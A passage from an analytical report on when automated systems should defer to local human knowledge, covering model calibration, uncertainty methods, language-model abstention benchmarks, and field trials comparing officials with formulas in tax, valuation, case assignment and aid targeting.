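At Kearney the model was almost perfectly calibrated in the growing season and badly overconfident outside it. It labeled 39% of the off-season scene "other", with an average confidence of 77%, and almost none of those labels were right. A user who accepted every label with at least 50% confidence would have accepted wrong labels across half the scene.

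Holding back some labelled cases for testing doesn't solve the problem if they come from the same events as the training cases. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) compares machine-learning models that map damaged buildings. One model, ChangeMamba, did best on the standard split between training and test images but poorly on disasters absent from its training data. The researchers suspect that it had memorised features of particular events and places. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) reports that changes to a model's design brought gains of up to 27% on unseen disasters, compared with at most 5% on familiar ones. A review by Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, still lists new events and regions as an open difficulty.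 These studies measured accuracy rather than confidence, but a relief agency that chose its confidence cut-off using familiar disasters would face the same problem.

### Disagreement among several models

Engineers can also train several models on the same task, each from a different random start or a different sample of the data, and compare their answers. The models tend to agree when the training data determine the answer, but they may disagree on a kind of case that was absent from training, so wide disagreement is a warning. Engineers can make this comparison without labels from the new place, but they need labelled cases to decide how much disagreement is too much.

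Kolluru and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that takes less computation. They ran a single model 20 times, switching off a random part of its final stage each time, and averaged the probabilities. They then calculated the entropy of the average, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the classes. Entropy rose off season at all eight sites, and they recommend using such measures instead of the ordinary confidence score where the season might be wrong.

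Their figures support this advice less firmly than its wording suggests. Average confidence also fell at all eight sites, as it should have, though usually by far too little. The individual runs matched the model's ordinary output on at least 98% of pixels, so they hardly disagreed about the most likely class. A user would also have to choose a cut-off, and one low enough to flag Kearney's off-season map would also flag six of the eight growing-season maps, all of which were more accurate than that map. The rise in entropy is therefore most useful to someone who already has a good map of the same place for comparison.

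Several separately trained models might detect when the system is out of its depth better than dropout in the final stage, which captures only part of the model's uncertainty. But models that share inputs and training data can make the same mistakes. If ten planting models all treat a dry crust as dry soil, they will agree even when the soil underneath is wet.

### Unusual inputs

Another approach is to check the input instead of the answer, by measuring how far each new input is from the most similar ones in the training data and flagging it if the distance exceeds a limit. The limit might be the distance that only 5% of ordinary cases exceed. This requires no record of right and wrong answers, so a service can use it from its first day.

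Automatic checks work best on faults in the data. Kolluru and colleagues deliberately damaged the images for 14 of their sites. Each image has six bands, which record different wavelengths of light. Filling a band with zeros always did more harm than filling it with its own average, but a simple check for impossible values would catch the zeros. That check would miss a band filled with its average, which a check on how much each band varies would catch. Of the bands filled with their averages, red did the most damage in every region. Clouds are easier to handle because the imagery comes with data that mark clouds and shadows. The maps stayed reliable while simulated cloud or shadow covered less than 15% of the scene and became unreliable above 25%, and a user can turn those figures directly into a rule.

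An unusual input does not always lead to a wrong answer. On the off-season images, a score that penalises both missed and false labels fell to between 12% and 19% of its growing-season level for crops, but stayed at 66% to 93% for open water, built-up land and other land cover. A detector that rejected every off-season image would discard usable maps of lakes and towns. It would also fail to flag the field with the collapsed drain, because a dry surface is normal in planting season.

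### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers and guarantees how often it will include the right one. Suppose the planting service estimates soil moisture. Its designers set aside 99 fields where somebody has measured the true value and rank the service's errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 6 percentage points, the service reports every new estimate as plus or minus 6 points. It could then recommend sowing when the whole range is below 30% moisture, as with an estimate of 22%, and defer to the farmer when the range includes 30%, as with an estimate of 27%.

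The guarantee follows from ranking the new field's error together with those of the other 99. If the new field is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, the range contains the true value. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the ranges will be wide.

Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 fields was equally likely beforehand. This holds if somebody drew all 100 at random from one pool. It may fail if 99 of them come from last year, or from the farms nearest the research station. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations "all too common" and warns that the ranges may then not contain the true value at the stated rate.

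A change in the mix of cases can be enough to violate the assumption. In a test reported in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the method met its guarantee on images from the usual source, but its coverage fell below the guaranteed level when the researchers resampled the same images to change the mix of diagnoses. The same could happen to a crop map if many farmers in a district switched from one crop to another. The remedy is to collect a fresh set of labelled cases in each new setting.

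Even where the guarantee holds, it holds only on average. For example, if the ranges contain the true value for 95% of ordinary fields, which make up 90% of the total, and for only 45% of the other fields, overall coverage is still 90%. *Spatial Conformal Inference through Localized Quantile Regression* (2024) states that no method can guarantee the rate for every kind of input without further assumptions about the data. *GeoConformal prediction* (2024) adds that the problem is worse with geographical data because observations are spread so unevenly over the land.

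A less specific answer can still be more useful than no answer. When Kolluru and colleagues merged three pairs of classes that the crop model often confused, such as forest and wetlands, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on average and by 19 points in Canada. Merging classes cannot lower accuracy, so only the size of the gain is informative.

### Language models and incomplete questions

A language model that recognises a question is incomplete can decline to answer or ask for the missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. In one example, a dog is prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The datasets also contain answerable questions, so a model cannot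 score well by always abstaining, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out.

The 20 models were from 2024 and early 2025. Their abstention rates ranged from almost perfect on a set of known mysteries to almost zero on a set of medical cases. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Some models expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

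*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how often models notice missing information and how often they abstain. Gu and colleagues gave models questions with a missing premise and used another language model to judge from the written reasoning whether each had recognised the gap. Before special training, the models abstained on only 19% to 41% of these questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, raised the rate for one Qwen3 model from 21% to 64%. After this training the model noticed the gap in 78% of cases, so in at least 14% it noticed the gap and still answered. Gu and colleagues then trained models to state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it is not. These models abstained almost every time they noticed a gap, but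 they still failed to notice some.

Another way to detect gaps is to read a model's internal activity instead of its words. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that a simple detector of this kind flagged incomplete turns in a conversation far more precisely than chance. Using the detector to decide when to ask a question worked almost as well as using the true labels.

Without such additions, open-weight models, which anyone can download, still often guessed in 2026. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five of these models 142 factual questions, once complete and once with a key detail removed. For instance, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 34% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with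 39% for the complete questions. Three-quarters of all wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, and only 6% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption.

Leading proprietary models did better when the gap was obvious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes 500 prompts that refer to something absent, such as a missing attachment. Mythos 5 avoided inventing the missing item in 82% of cases, compared with 91% to 94% for three earlier Claude models. Anthropic says this is because Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the newer model invents inputs less often than previous models but abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions.

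Admitting ignorance of general facts is a different skill, and the best models are now good at it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%, meaning that of the questions it did not answer correctly, it answered 4% wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest.

Tests using medical questions show how much the format matters. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), researchers removed either the right answer or the context from exam questions and added an option saying it was missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly chose that option on 83 of 100 questions in one version and 88 in the other. *PSEBench* (2026) has 1,362 patient-safety cases, each with a missing fact that models can ask for. The leading Claude, Gemini and GPT models asked roughly one question per case, while three specialised medical models almost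 never asked. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, usually asked four or more questions, but seldom about the missing fact.

Models did much worse when patients asked for help with a situation the models could not observe. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), researchers told six models not to infer anything they had not observed about the patient's state. The models still made errors on 47.5% of questions on average, and the best combination of model and context had an error rate of 28%.

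*MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to the planting service. It used real exchanges between members of the American public and agricultural experts. At each point the model had to choose between answering and asking for more information. The best models chose correctly 63% of the time. These models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The results vary largely with how plainly the text shows that something is missing, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. A missing attachment is easy to spot, but a farmer's question about whether to sow a dry field on Thursday looks complete and contains no hint of the drain.

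### Two fields with identical readings

Suppose that for two fields, A and B, the satellite gives 22% surface moisture, the forecast is dry, and the service's records list the same soil and slope. The right answer is to sow field A on Thursday because it drains well, but to wait on field B because it has the collapsed drain.

Let x stand for everything the system receives about a field, and let g be any calculation that uses only x. It could be a confidence score, the disagreement among ten models, the distance from the training data or the width of a conformal range. Because x is the same for both fields:

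g(x for A) = g(x for B)

Any cut-off on g therefore flags both fields or neither. A better model doesn't help, because the argument holds for every possible g. Flagging at random doesn't help either, since it gives A and B the same chance of being flagged.

The inputs need not match exactly for this limit to apply. Suppose that fields with collapsed drains produce each combination of readings just as often, in proportion, as other fields do. Then for every detector that uses only those readings:

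P(flag | collapsed drain) = P(flag | working drain)

In the 1,000-field example, flags improved decisions overall only if odd fields were at least 3.4 times as likely as ordinary ones to be flagged, but here the two are equally likely to be flagged.

Past records can still show how common the problem is. If 10% of fields with these readings were too wet to sow, and a failed sowing is costly enough, it may be worth checking with every farmer whose field has those readings. A language model might also suggest a question about drains from general knowledge of farming. Neither the records nor the model can pick out field B before somebody replies. Adding an input, such as last year's yield or a probe reading, changes x and may separate the two fields.

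### Outcomes and second sources

The outcome itself is the slowest outside information to arrive. An outcome monitor stores each forecast with its stated confidence and later compares it with what happened. Suppose the service gives 90% confidence for each of 50 fields. About five should fail, but 11 do. If the true failure rate were 10% and the fields failed independently, chance would produce 11 or more failures only about once in 100 times. That is a good reason to investigate, but an engineer who watches 200 districts should expect about two such alarms each season from chance alone.

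Monitors are good at detecting an assumption that has become outdated across a whole district, for example after a switch to a different maize, but they are poor at finding one collapsed drain. If drains have been collapsing at a steady rate for years, the stated 90% may already include those failures, and the monitor will detect nothing. Outcomes also arrive late, so the service may repeat the same mistake in hundreds of recommendations before the first seedlings fail to appear. The record of outcomes is also incomplete, because when a farmer rejects advice to sow, nobody learns whether the seed would have grown.

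A second measurement can reveal a misleading satellite reading before anyone sows. A probe at root depth, for example, would detect the wet soil under field B's crust. To choose how large a difference should trigger an alarm, engineers need pairs of satellite and probe readings from a period when both were working. If the two seldom differ by more than 5 points, a difference of 15 is worth investigating.

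Disagreement between the satellite and the probe does not show which is wrong. If 10 fields in 1,000 have collapsed drains and another 20 have faulty probes, two-thirds of the alarms will come from faulty probes. The system should therefore ask the farmer rather than let the probe overrule the satellite. Agreement can also mislead, for instance when the probe sits in the one dry corner of a wet field.

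A second source can be a document or a person as well as an instrument. The off-season crop maps had high confidence scores, but the model received its images without dates or coordinates. Anyone who compared the image dates with a local planting calendar could have rejected the maps at once. Residents can report things that nobody thought to measure, such as a smell of gas or a missing bridge. A lack of flood reports is harder to interpret, because it may mean that there is no flood or that the phone mast is down.

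### Signals from everyday use and random site checks

Complaints cost almost nothing to collect. A service should count them per 1,000 recommendations and compare each district's rate with its own past rate, since a sudden doubling in one district suggests a local cause. Comparing districts with each other is less reliable, because farmers who have no phone credit or don't expect a reply do not complain.

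Overrides can locate a problem more precisely. If 8% of farmers normally reject the recommended date, we would expect one or two rejections among 20 farmers along one canal. Nine would suggest that the farmers have information the service lacks. Neighbours copy one another, so nine rejections may be weaker evidence than nine independent judgements, but phoning two of the farmers may be enough to find out why they rejected the date.

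Yield records and field surveys arrive too late to save the crop, but the service can use them to score its past recommendations if it saved the inputs and its confidence at the time of each one.

Complaints and overrides reveal only errors that somebody noticed. To estimate how many others there are, the service can send inspectors to fields chosen at random, including fields where confidence was high and nobody objected. If p is the expected error rate and d the acceptable margin of error, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence is about:

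n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 checks. Halving the margin would take four times as many. The number is almost the same whether the service covers 20,000 fields or two million.

When errors are rare, it is easier to work out how many error-free checks would rule out a given error rate. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, the chance of 59 random checks finding no error would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 error-free checks are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 5%. Equally strong evidence that it is below 1% takes 299 error-free checks.

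Suppose a service makes 20,000 recommendations in a season. Its detectors flag 2,000, and inspectors make site visits to check a random 400 of the other 18,000. They find that 12 were wrong, or 3%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. That implies the detectors missed roughly 540 errors, and plausibly anywhere from 240 to 840. If farmers complained about 90 genuine errors among those 18,000 recommendations, they noticed about one in six of the errors that the detectors missed.

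The inspectors must be able to find the right answer, which for field B means digging below the crust. They should record their own judgement before seeing the service's recommendation, so that it does not influence them. Visiting ten fields in each village saves travel but gives less information per visit, because neighbouring fields tend to share problems. With a correlation of 0.2 between fields in the same village, 400 such visits give about as much information as 143 independent ones.

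The service can then use the estimate to decide whether to ask everyone. If a bad sowing date wastes $100, hidden errors at a rate of 3% cost an average of $3 per field. A text message about drainage that prevented a third of these errors would save $1 per field, so it would be worth sending if it cost 50 cents. If the true rate were 1.3%, at the bottom of the plausible range, the message would save only about 43 cents, and the service might want more site checks before deciding.

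## Field trials that set local judgement against central rules

The 1,000-field example used known success rates for the farmers and the system, but a real agency seldom knows how often its own staff are right. Researchers can find out with a field trial in which people on site make some of the decisions and a formula makes the rest. Two such trials in Senegal's tax administration had opposite results. Inspectors did better than a formula at choosing which firms to audit, but officials did much worse than a formula at valuing property.

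### Choosing which firms to audit

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose every firm they audited. They followed no formula, but tended to avoid small firms and those the administration had recently audited. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, run with the administration, in which a risk score selected half of the annual audit programme and inspectors selected the rest.

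The score was a fixed formula that added up two kinds of warning sign, discrepancies and anomalies. A discrepancy is a conflict between a firm's tax return and somebody else's records, such as declaring fewer sales than its customs files imply. An anomaly is a difference from similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, explain that they gave discrepancies more weight because an anomaly might only reflect bad management or a bad year. They used a formula rather than a machine-learning model because they wanted inspectors to understand it and had few digital records of past audits to train a model on.

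The inspectors submitted their lists first, without knowing which firms the algorithm would choose. The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax office by risk score and took about as many from the top as the inspectors had picked. The trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), lists 317 full audits, which a team carries out at the firm's premises, and 798 short audits, which one inspector does from the office. A computer had picked 202 of the short audits at random.

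Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the algorithm had selected it. The audits the algorithm selected also detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. The algorithm did not reduce corruption, although one argument for taking the choice away from inspectors is that it leaves less room for bribery.

The 47% is a revised estimate. The 2022 version of the study, which used partial data on outcomes, found no significant difference in the amounts that the two methods recovered. Bachas and colleagues' 2025 version, issued through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, gives 89% less evasion and an 18-point gap in audits carried out. The World Bank's current abstract and Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, both give 47% and 17 points. None of these abstracts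 explains the change. The World Bank's reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran the code on the confidential data and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. Their check rules out discrepancies between the code and the published tables but cannot show whether the inspectors recorded their audits correctly. Inspectors did better in both recent versions, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

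It is also unclear how much of that lead came from choosing better firms. The researchers had marked the outside cases "New methods" in the inspectors' spreadsheets, so inspectors could neglect them in favour of their own picks. If inspectors carried out 70% of their own cases and 53% of the algorithm's, and audits never carried out counted as finding nothing, the algorithm's list would yield 24% less evasion even if every completed audit found the same amount. In the early data, inspectors opened fewer of the algorithm's cases among firms of almost every size, so their preference for large firms cannot fully explain the gap. They may have disliked being told whom to audit, or recognised cases that would lead nowhere.

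This hardly changes the practical result for an administration that has to rely on the same inspectors, since an audit that nobody carries out raises no money. But it matters to anyone using the trial to measure local knowledge, because the inspectors were being compared with the formula and also produced the results used for the comparison.

A weak formula could also explain the result, so Bachas and colleagues tested a machine-learning alternative. They used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues 2025, *README*), and estimate that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately. This test is also limited, because the evasion data used to train a model can come only from audited firms.

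The early results suggest that missing data mattered more than the type of formula. The risk score was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion when the administration had outside records on a firm, such as customs files, and less likely when it did not. The administration had such records for only about 28% of taxpayers. These figures come from the preliminary version and may not have survived the later corrections, but they would be expected if the inspectors' advantage came from knowing facts that the formula lacked.

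### Valuing property

Property owners in Senegal owe an annual tax based on the rent their property could earn. Most rental agreements in Dakar, the capital, are informal and few sales reach the official records, so the administration used to send officials to look at each building, talk to the occupants and estimate a value. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) tested this practice during the country's first digital property tax census.

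The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with about 41,600 plots, into two groups. Officials in one group went on using their own judgement, while those in the other recorded 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of fence or whether there was a balcony. A formula then calculated each property's value from these entries, the neighbourhood and the built area, which the researchers measured from satellite images. They also valued the same properties with a simpler formula that used location, built area and number of floors but none of the officials' entries. They fitted both formulas to 4,916 valuations by licensed assessors, using elastic-net regression, a basic statistical learning method.

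Those assessors, whose daily fee is ten times what the officials earn, also provided the benchmark valuations. The main results cover 2,289 properties that they valued. The table scales errors so that the officials' average is 100, and gives the typical tax rate for the cheapest and most expensive fifths of properties.

| | Officials' judgement | Formula with officials' entries | Formula without officials' entries |
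|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 100 | 55 | 44 |
| Tax rate, cheapest fifth (4.4% under the tax code) | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Tax rate, most expensive fifth (8.6% under the tax code) | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

When officials used their judgement, owners of the most expensive properties paid a lower rate than owners of the cheapest, the reverse of what the law intends. Owners of similar properties also received very different bills. Which official visited explained 34% of the variation in errors when officials used their judgement, compared with 9% when they only entered features into the formula.

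Knebelmann and colleagues found little sign that bribery explained why officials undervalued expensive properties. When they showed officials photographs of properties and asked for a value, the officials undervalued the expensive ones just as they had in the field, although they had nothing to gain. The pattern was also similar whether or not the officials had met the owner. The researchers conclude that the officials did not know what expensive property was worth. The officials also showed bias, valuing a photographed property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired.

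The 18 features should have helped the formula, which explained 90% of the variation in values with the assessors' entries and 86% without the features. But officials made mistakes when they entered them, most damagingly for the type of cladding, which has six categories that take some technical knowledge to tell apart. Compared with the assessors' entries, the officials' entries added about 1.9 million CFA francs to the average error, which made the formula less accurate than it was without the features. False reports did similar harm in the 1,000-field example. This hybrid was a form of asking, and it failed because officials could not reliably report the facts it needed.

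The same assessors supplied both the training data and the standard of comparison, which could have favoured the formulas. Knebelmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only properties that had played no part in building the formulas, and the results hardly changed. They also built weaker formulas from values that owners and tenants gave in surveys. These still did better than the officials, although only the difference in median error was statistically significant. All of these checks treat the assessors' valuations as the truth, but an assessor who looks at a building from the street can misjudge it.

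Officials kept one advantage, in valuing the cheapest fifth of properties. Both formulas tended to set these values too high, by about a quarter in the typical case, while officials set them about a sixth too low. The officials seemed to make better use of local information there, for example when they met the owner or when tenants could tell them the rent. Their average error was larger than the formula's even in this group, but an administration that considers overcharging a poor owner worse than undercharging one by the same amount could reasonably prefer the officials' mistakes. *Adopting an algorithm improves tax equity* suggests using location and built area to predict which properties are cheapest, leaving those to officials and applying the simpler formula to the rest. This would be selective deferring as Madras and colleagues describe it, and it is feasible because the satellite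 data can roughly identify the cases to hand over.

### Why the inspectors won and the valuers lost

The tax inspectors had far more experience than the valuers. Inspectors specialise in a sector or an area and can see the same firms year after year. The valuers were 268 temporary employees with four days of training, and about two-thirds had never worked for the administration before. Both groups had access to their cases, but only the inspectors had much chance to learn from them. Access alone is a poor reason to defer to somebody, as the seaweed farmers who overlooked pod size also showed. Knebelmann and colleagues estimate that more training or stricter selection would not have improved the valuations much.

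The data also suited valuing property better than detecting tax evasion. Property values in Dakar differ mostly because of size and neighbourhood, which a distant office can measure without anybody's cooperation, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to keep the relevant facts out of the records. Thousands of professional valuations were also available to train the valuation formula, but nobody had comparable data on how much tax firms actually evaded.

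Finally, the researchers measured success differently in the two trials. In the property trial, an outsider valued the same kinds of building in both groups of neighbourhoods, whatever the official or the formula had decided. In the audit trial, inspectors found evasion only if they looked for it, and how much they found depended on how hard they looked. The property result is therefore much better evidence about whether local judgement or the central rule was right.

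The comparison also suggests that an agency could use random expert checks, like those described for the planting service, to find errors in its staff's judgements before choosing between staff and a formula. Officials in Dakar typically valued the most expensive fifth of properties at only 23% of the assessors' figure, but the administration could not measure this gap without independent valuations.

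### Knowing the people who do the work

Local knowledge can be about colleagues as well as places. At OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, team leaders used to decide which legal analyst handled each case against a firm. In 2023 the agency randomly chose some analysts to have their cases assigned by an algorithm, while team leaders kept assigning cases to the others. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) covers 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

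The algorithm was an optimisation program with fixed rules and no machine learning. It tried to fit as many cases as possible into the analysts' working time, given each case's complexity and the agency's deadline for acting on it. It also spread the work more evenly. Analysts finished cases on time about 40% of the time when team leaders assigned them, and the rate was about 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm did. The difference grew as the backlog built up. Fines and appeals were statistically indistinguishable between the two groups, so the team leaders do not seem to have gained speed by accepting sloppier work.

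Ferreira and Cermeño León found that team leaders gave complex cases to experienced analysts and that this link disappeared when the algorithm assigned cases. The algorithm had no data on how well analysts wrote, knew the law in a given sector or coped with deadlines. Team leaders knew some of this from working with them every day. The agency had also planned the assignments before hiring 34 of the analysts, so the algorithm drew up their lists before anyone knew who they would be. A better algorithm with the same inputs could not have solved that problem, but assigning the cases after the new staff arrived might have helped.

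This trial avoids part of the problem with the Senegalese audits, because team leaders chose the cases and different people, the analysts, worked on them. But it changed two things at once, removing the team leaders' judgement and evening out workloads. Ferreira and Cermeño León caution that the result applies to this particular algorithm and agency, which was coping with a backlog and a sudden intake of temporary staff. Letting team leaders override the algorithm might have worked better.

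They also tested having the same software suggest completion dates, which analysts saw for randomly chosen cases and were free to ignore. The suggestions raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points, mostly among cases that team leaders had assigned. The software was therefore useful for planning the work, even though it was worse than the team leaders at choosing who should do it.

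An experiment in Paraguay measured more directly what supervisors know about their staff. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, studied agricultural extension agents, government employees who visit farmers to give advice. The agriculture ministry planned to give some agents mobile phones that would let supervisors track their location. Before a random draw decided who received a phone, the researchers asked supervisors which agents should have priority. They could then compare the effect of a phone on the agents supervisors had recommended with its effect on the others.

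The agents whom supervisors had prioritised responded more to the monitoring, so the supervisors knew something useful. This design separates knowledge from effort better than the audit trial because supervisors gave their rankings before the draw and did not control its outcome. The supervisors might still have watched their chosen agents more closely once the phones arrived.

Dal Bó and colleagues found that the value of this knowledge depends on how many agents get phones and on how much the ministry can work out for itself. Choosing the right agents matters a great deal if the ministry can afford only a few phones, but not if every agent gets one. A ministry that runs a pilot first can also use the results to predict which types of agent will respond, so it needs the supervisors less. In the models of delegation described earlier, the case for letting a subordinate decide similarly depends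 on what the head office can learn without them.

### Choosing who receives help

Anti-poverty programmes have to find poor households in places where few people have a recorded income. A common method is the proxy means test, a statistical formula that uses things a visitor can check, such as the material of the roof, to estimate how much a household spends. The alternative is to let the village decide. This risks elite capture, where powerful residents steer benefits to themselves and their relatives.

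*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of choosing who should receive a small one-off cash payment in 640 Indonesian villages and hamlets. Some places used a formula, known as a proxy means test. In others, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. A third group used a hybrid, in which residents ranked the households first and the formula was then used to check those they had ranked poorest. The researchers had already surveyed household spending, so they could score all three methods against the same poverty line of two dollars a day, adjusted for local prices.

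By that standard, the formula did slightly better: it misclassified about 30% of households, and the meetings and the hybrid misclassified about 3 percentage points more. Many of the extra errors involved households close to the line, and Alatas and colleagues judged the difference too small to affect poverty much in a typical programme. Residents were more satisfied where the community had chosen the recipients.

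To test for elite capture, the researchers limited some meetings to local leaders and opened others to the whole community. If leaders favoured their own families, the closed meetings should have produced worse choices, but elite capture did not explain the difference between the meetings and the formula. The payment was small, so this is weaker evidence about a programme worth a year's income, where leaders would have more reason to cheat.

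Alatas and colleagues suggest instead that villagers had a different idea of poverty. A spending survey counts two households as equally poor if they spend the same amount per person. Neighbours may also consider whether anyone in the household can earn more. A widow in poor health and a young couple having a bad month could have identical spending, and a village that put the widow first would be wrong only by the survey's definition. The difference is partly about values and partly about knowledge, since the widow's health also affects how poor she will be next year. The trial measured both satisfaction and spending, but its results could not establish which idea of poverty a government should use.

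The hybrid had the same problem as the one in Dakar, but for a different reason. The order of its steps limited what the meeting and the formula could each correct. A household that the meeting had ranked too high never reached the second stage, so the formula could not put it back on the list.

In Malawi, village chiefs chose who would receive subsidised farm supplies and food aid. In *Decentralization and Efficiency of Subsidy Targeting*, Basurto, Dupas and Robinson (2020) used repeated household surveys to compare the chiefs' choices with those a proxy means test would have produced. The study was not a randomised trial, so other differences are harder to rule out.

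They found that chiefs did favour relatives, but that this had only limited effects on how well the aid reached needy households. With farm supplies, the chiefs also tended to choose households that would get more out of them. Suppose a bag of fertiliser would add 50 kilograms of maize to the harvest of a village's poorest family, whose land is bad, and 150 kilograms to that of a slightly better-off neighbour. Under a poverty formula, the first family would get the bag and the chief's choice of the second would count as an error, even though it would give the village as a whole 100 kilograms more to eat.

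Whether that result is better depends on who eats the maize. Basurto and colleagues argue that the chiefs' choices could raise welfare because households in these villages often share with one another. If the neighbour keeps the whole harvest, the poorest family has lost its fertiliser and gained nothing. A government should therefore judge the same chief differently depending on whether it wants to help the poorest or produce more maize. The argument is weaker for food aid because food, unlike fertiliser, does not produce more on one family's land than on another's.

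### Leaving room to depart from the formula

Most of these trials gave the decision either to a person or to a formula, but a few tested arrangements in between. In *Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption*, Corral, Giné and colleagues (2020) worked with maize farmers in Mexico and examined separately how closely fertiliser advice fitted the individual plot and how free the farmer was to depart from it.

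A recommendation based on the average soil of a district will be wrong for many plots, and a farmer who knows that one corner floods can correct for it. A recommendation based on a soil test from the farmer's own plot already includes some of what the farmer could have added, so letting the farmer depart from it should improve the harvest less. That freedom may still be valuable to a farmer who wants to use less fertiliser because a failed harvest would leave the household in debt.

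Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested advice in a setting with higher stakes, child protection. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, they gave workers access to an algorithm's predictions while the workers decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, though they did not simply follow the algorithm. Notes from their discussions suggest that the predictions led them to pay more attention to other information in the case. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, although the trial did not test the algorithm alone.

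In Dakar, by contrast, combining people with a formula produced worse results than using remote data alone. The Senegalese officials classified cladding for a formula that made the decision, while the child protection workers weighed a prediction against information the algorithm may not have had. Knowing that a system is a hybrid is therefore little help in predicting how well it will perform. An agency has to know which part of the work it is giving to people and whether they are good at it.

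### What the trials show about more capable systems

None of the central rules in the randomised trials resembled today's best AI systems, so a better rule might have beaten local judgement where these lost. The Senegalese risk score added up ten indicators, the Peruvian program had almost no information about the analysts, and the proxy means test in Indonesia was an ordinary regression.

Tax and customs agencies elsewhere have had stronger results. According to the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*, researchers in Italy estimated that replacing the least productive tenth of audits with cases chosen by a trained algorithm would raise detected evasion by 38%. They worked from past audits, so their estimate does not account for inspectors who might refuse the new cases. In Paraguay's customs service, the share of inspections that found fraud rose from 18% to 73% when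 an algorithm chose the shipments, and the number of full inspections fell by about 70%. The higher share does not by itself show that the service caught more fraud, because a service that inspects only the most suspicious shipments will find fraud in a larger share of them even if it misses more in total.

When a simple formula beats people on site, that is therefore fairly strong evidence that a more capable system could too, although a simple formula's loss is only weak evidence against such a system. If a regression using location, built area and number of floors can value property in Dakar more accurately than officials, a better model trained on the same data should do at least as well, provided someone tests it there. The audit results don't support a similar inference. The random forest's modest gains suggest that more computation would not have helped much with the data available,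 but a modern system might also have read contracts, invoices and the inspectors' own notes.

Access to such material would matter more than the type of model. Much of what the Peruvian team leaders knew was absent from the agency's databases, but some of it could have been recorded. A language model could read an analyst's earlier drafts to judge how well the analyst wrote, or ask a team leader which analysts had handled mining cases. It would be harder to learn who becomes unreliable under pressure, partly because a team leader may not want to put that in writing. The trials show that such knowledge was valuable where the systems lacked it, but not how much of it a system could obtain by asking.

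Better predictions would also leave some practical obstacles in place. IGC describes an Indian tax administration whose machine-learning model accurately identified firms that existed only on paper, but inspections based on it did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The model was trained on signs of fraud that officials could not always legally act on, and the audit teams lacked the time and resources to follow up every case. Inspectors in Senegal could also leave cases unopened, even if the algorithm became more accurate.

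Capable AI systems could also help officials on site. The officials in Dakar valued property without software, but an official today could photograph a building and ask a language model to estimate its rent. Trials of farm chatbots, which a later section describes, have begun to test this kind of help. A new trial in tax or welfare would need at least three groups: staff working alone, staff with the system, and the system alone. To avoid the weakness of the Senegalese audit trial, it should also keep inspectors from knowing who selected each case and have an independent team re-examine a random sample, including cases that nobody selected.

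## Laboratory experiments and agency records on overriding

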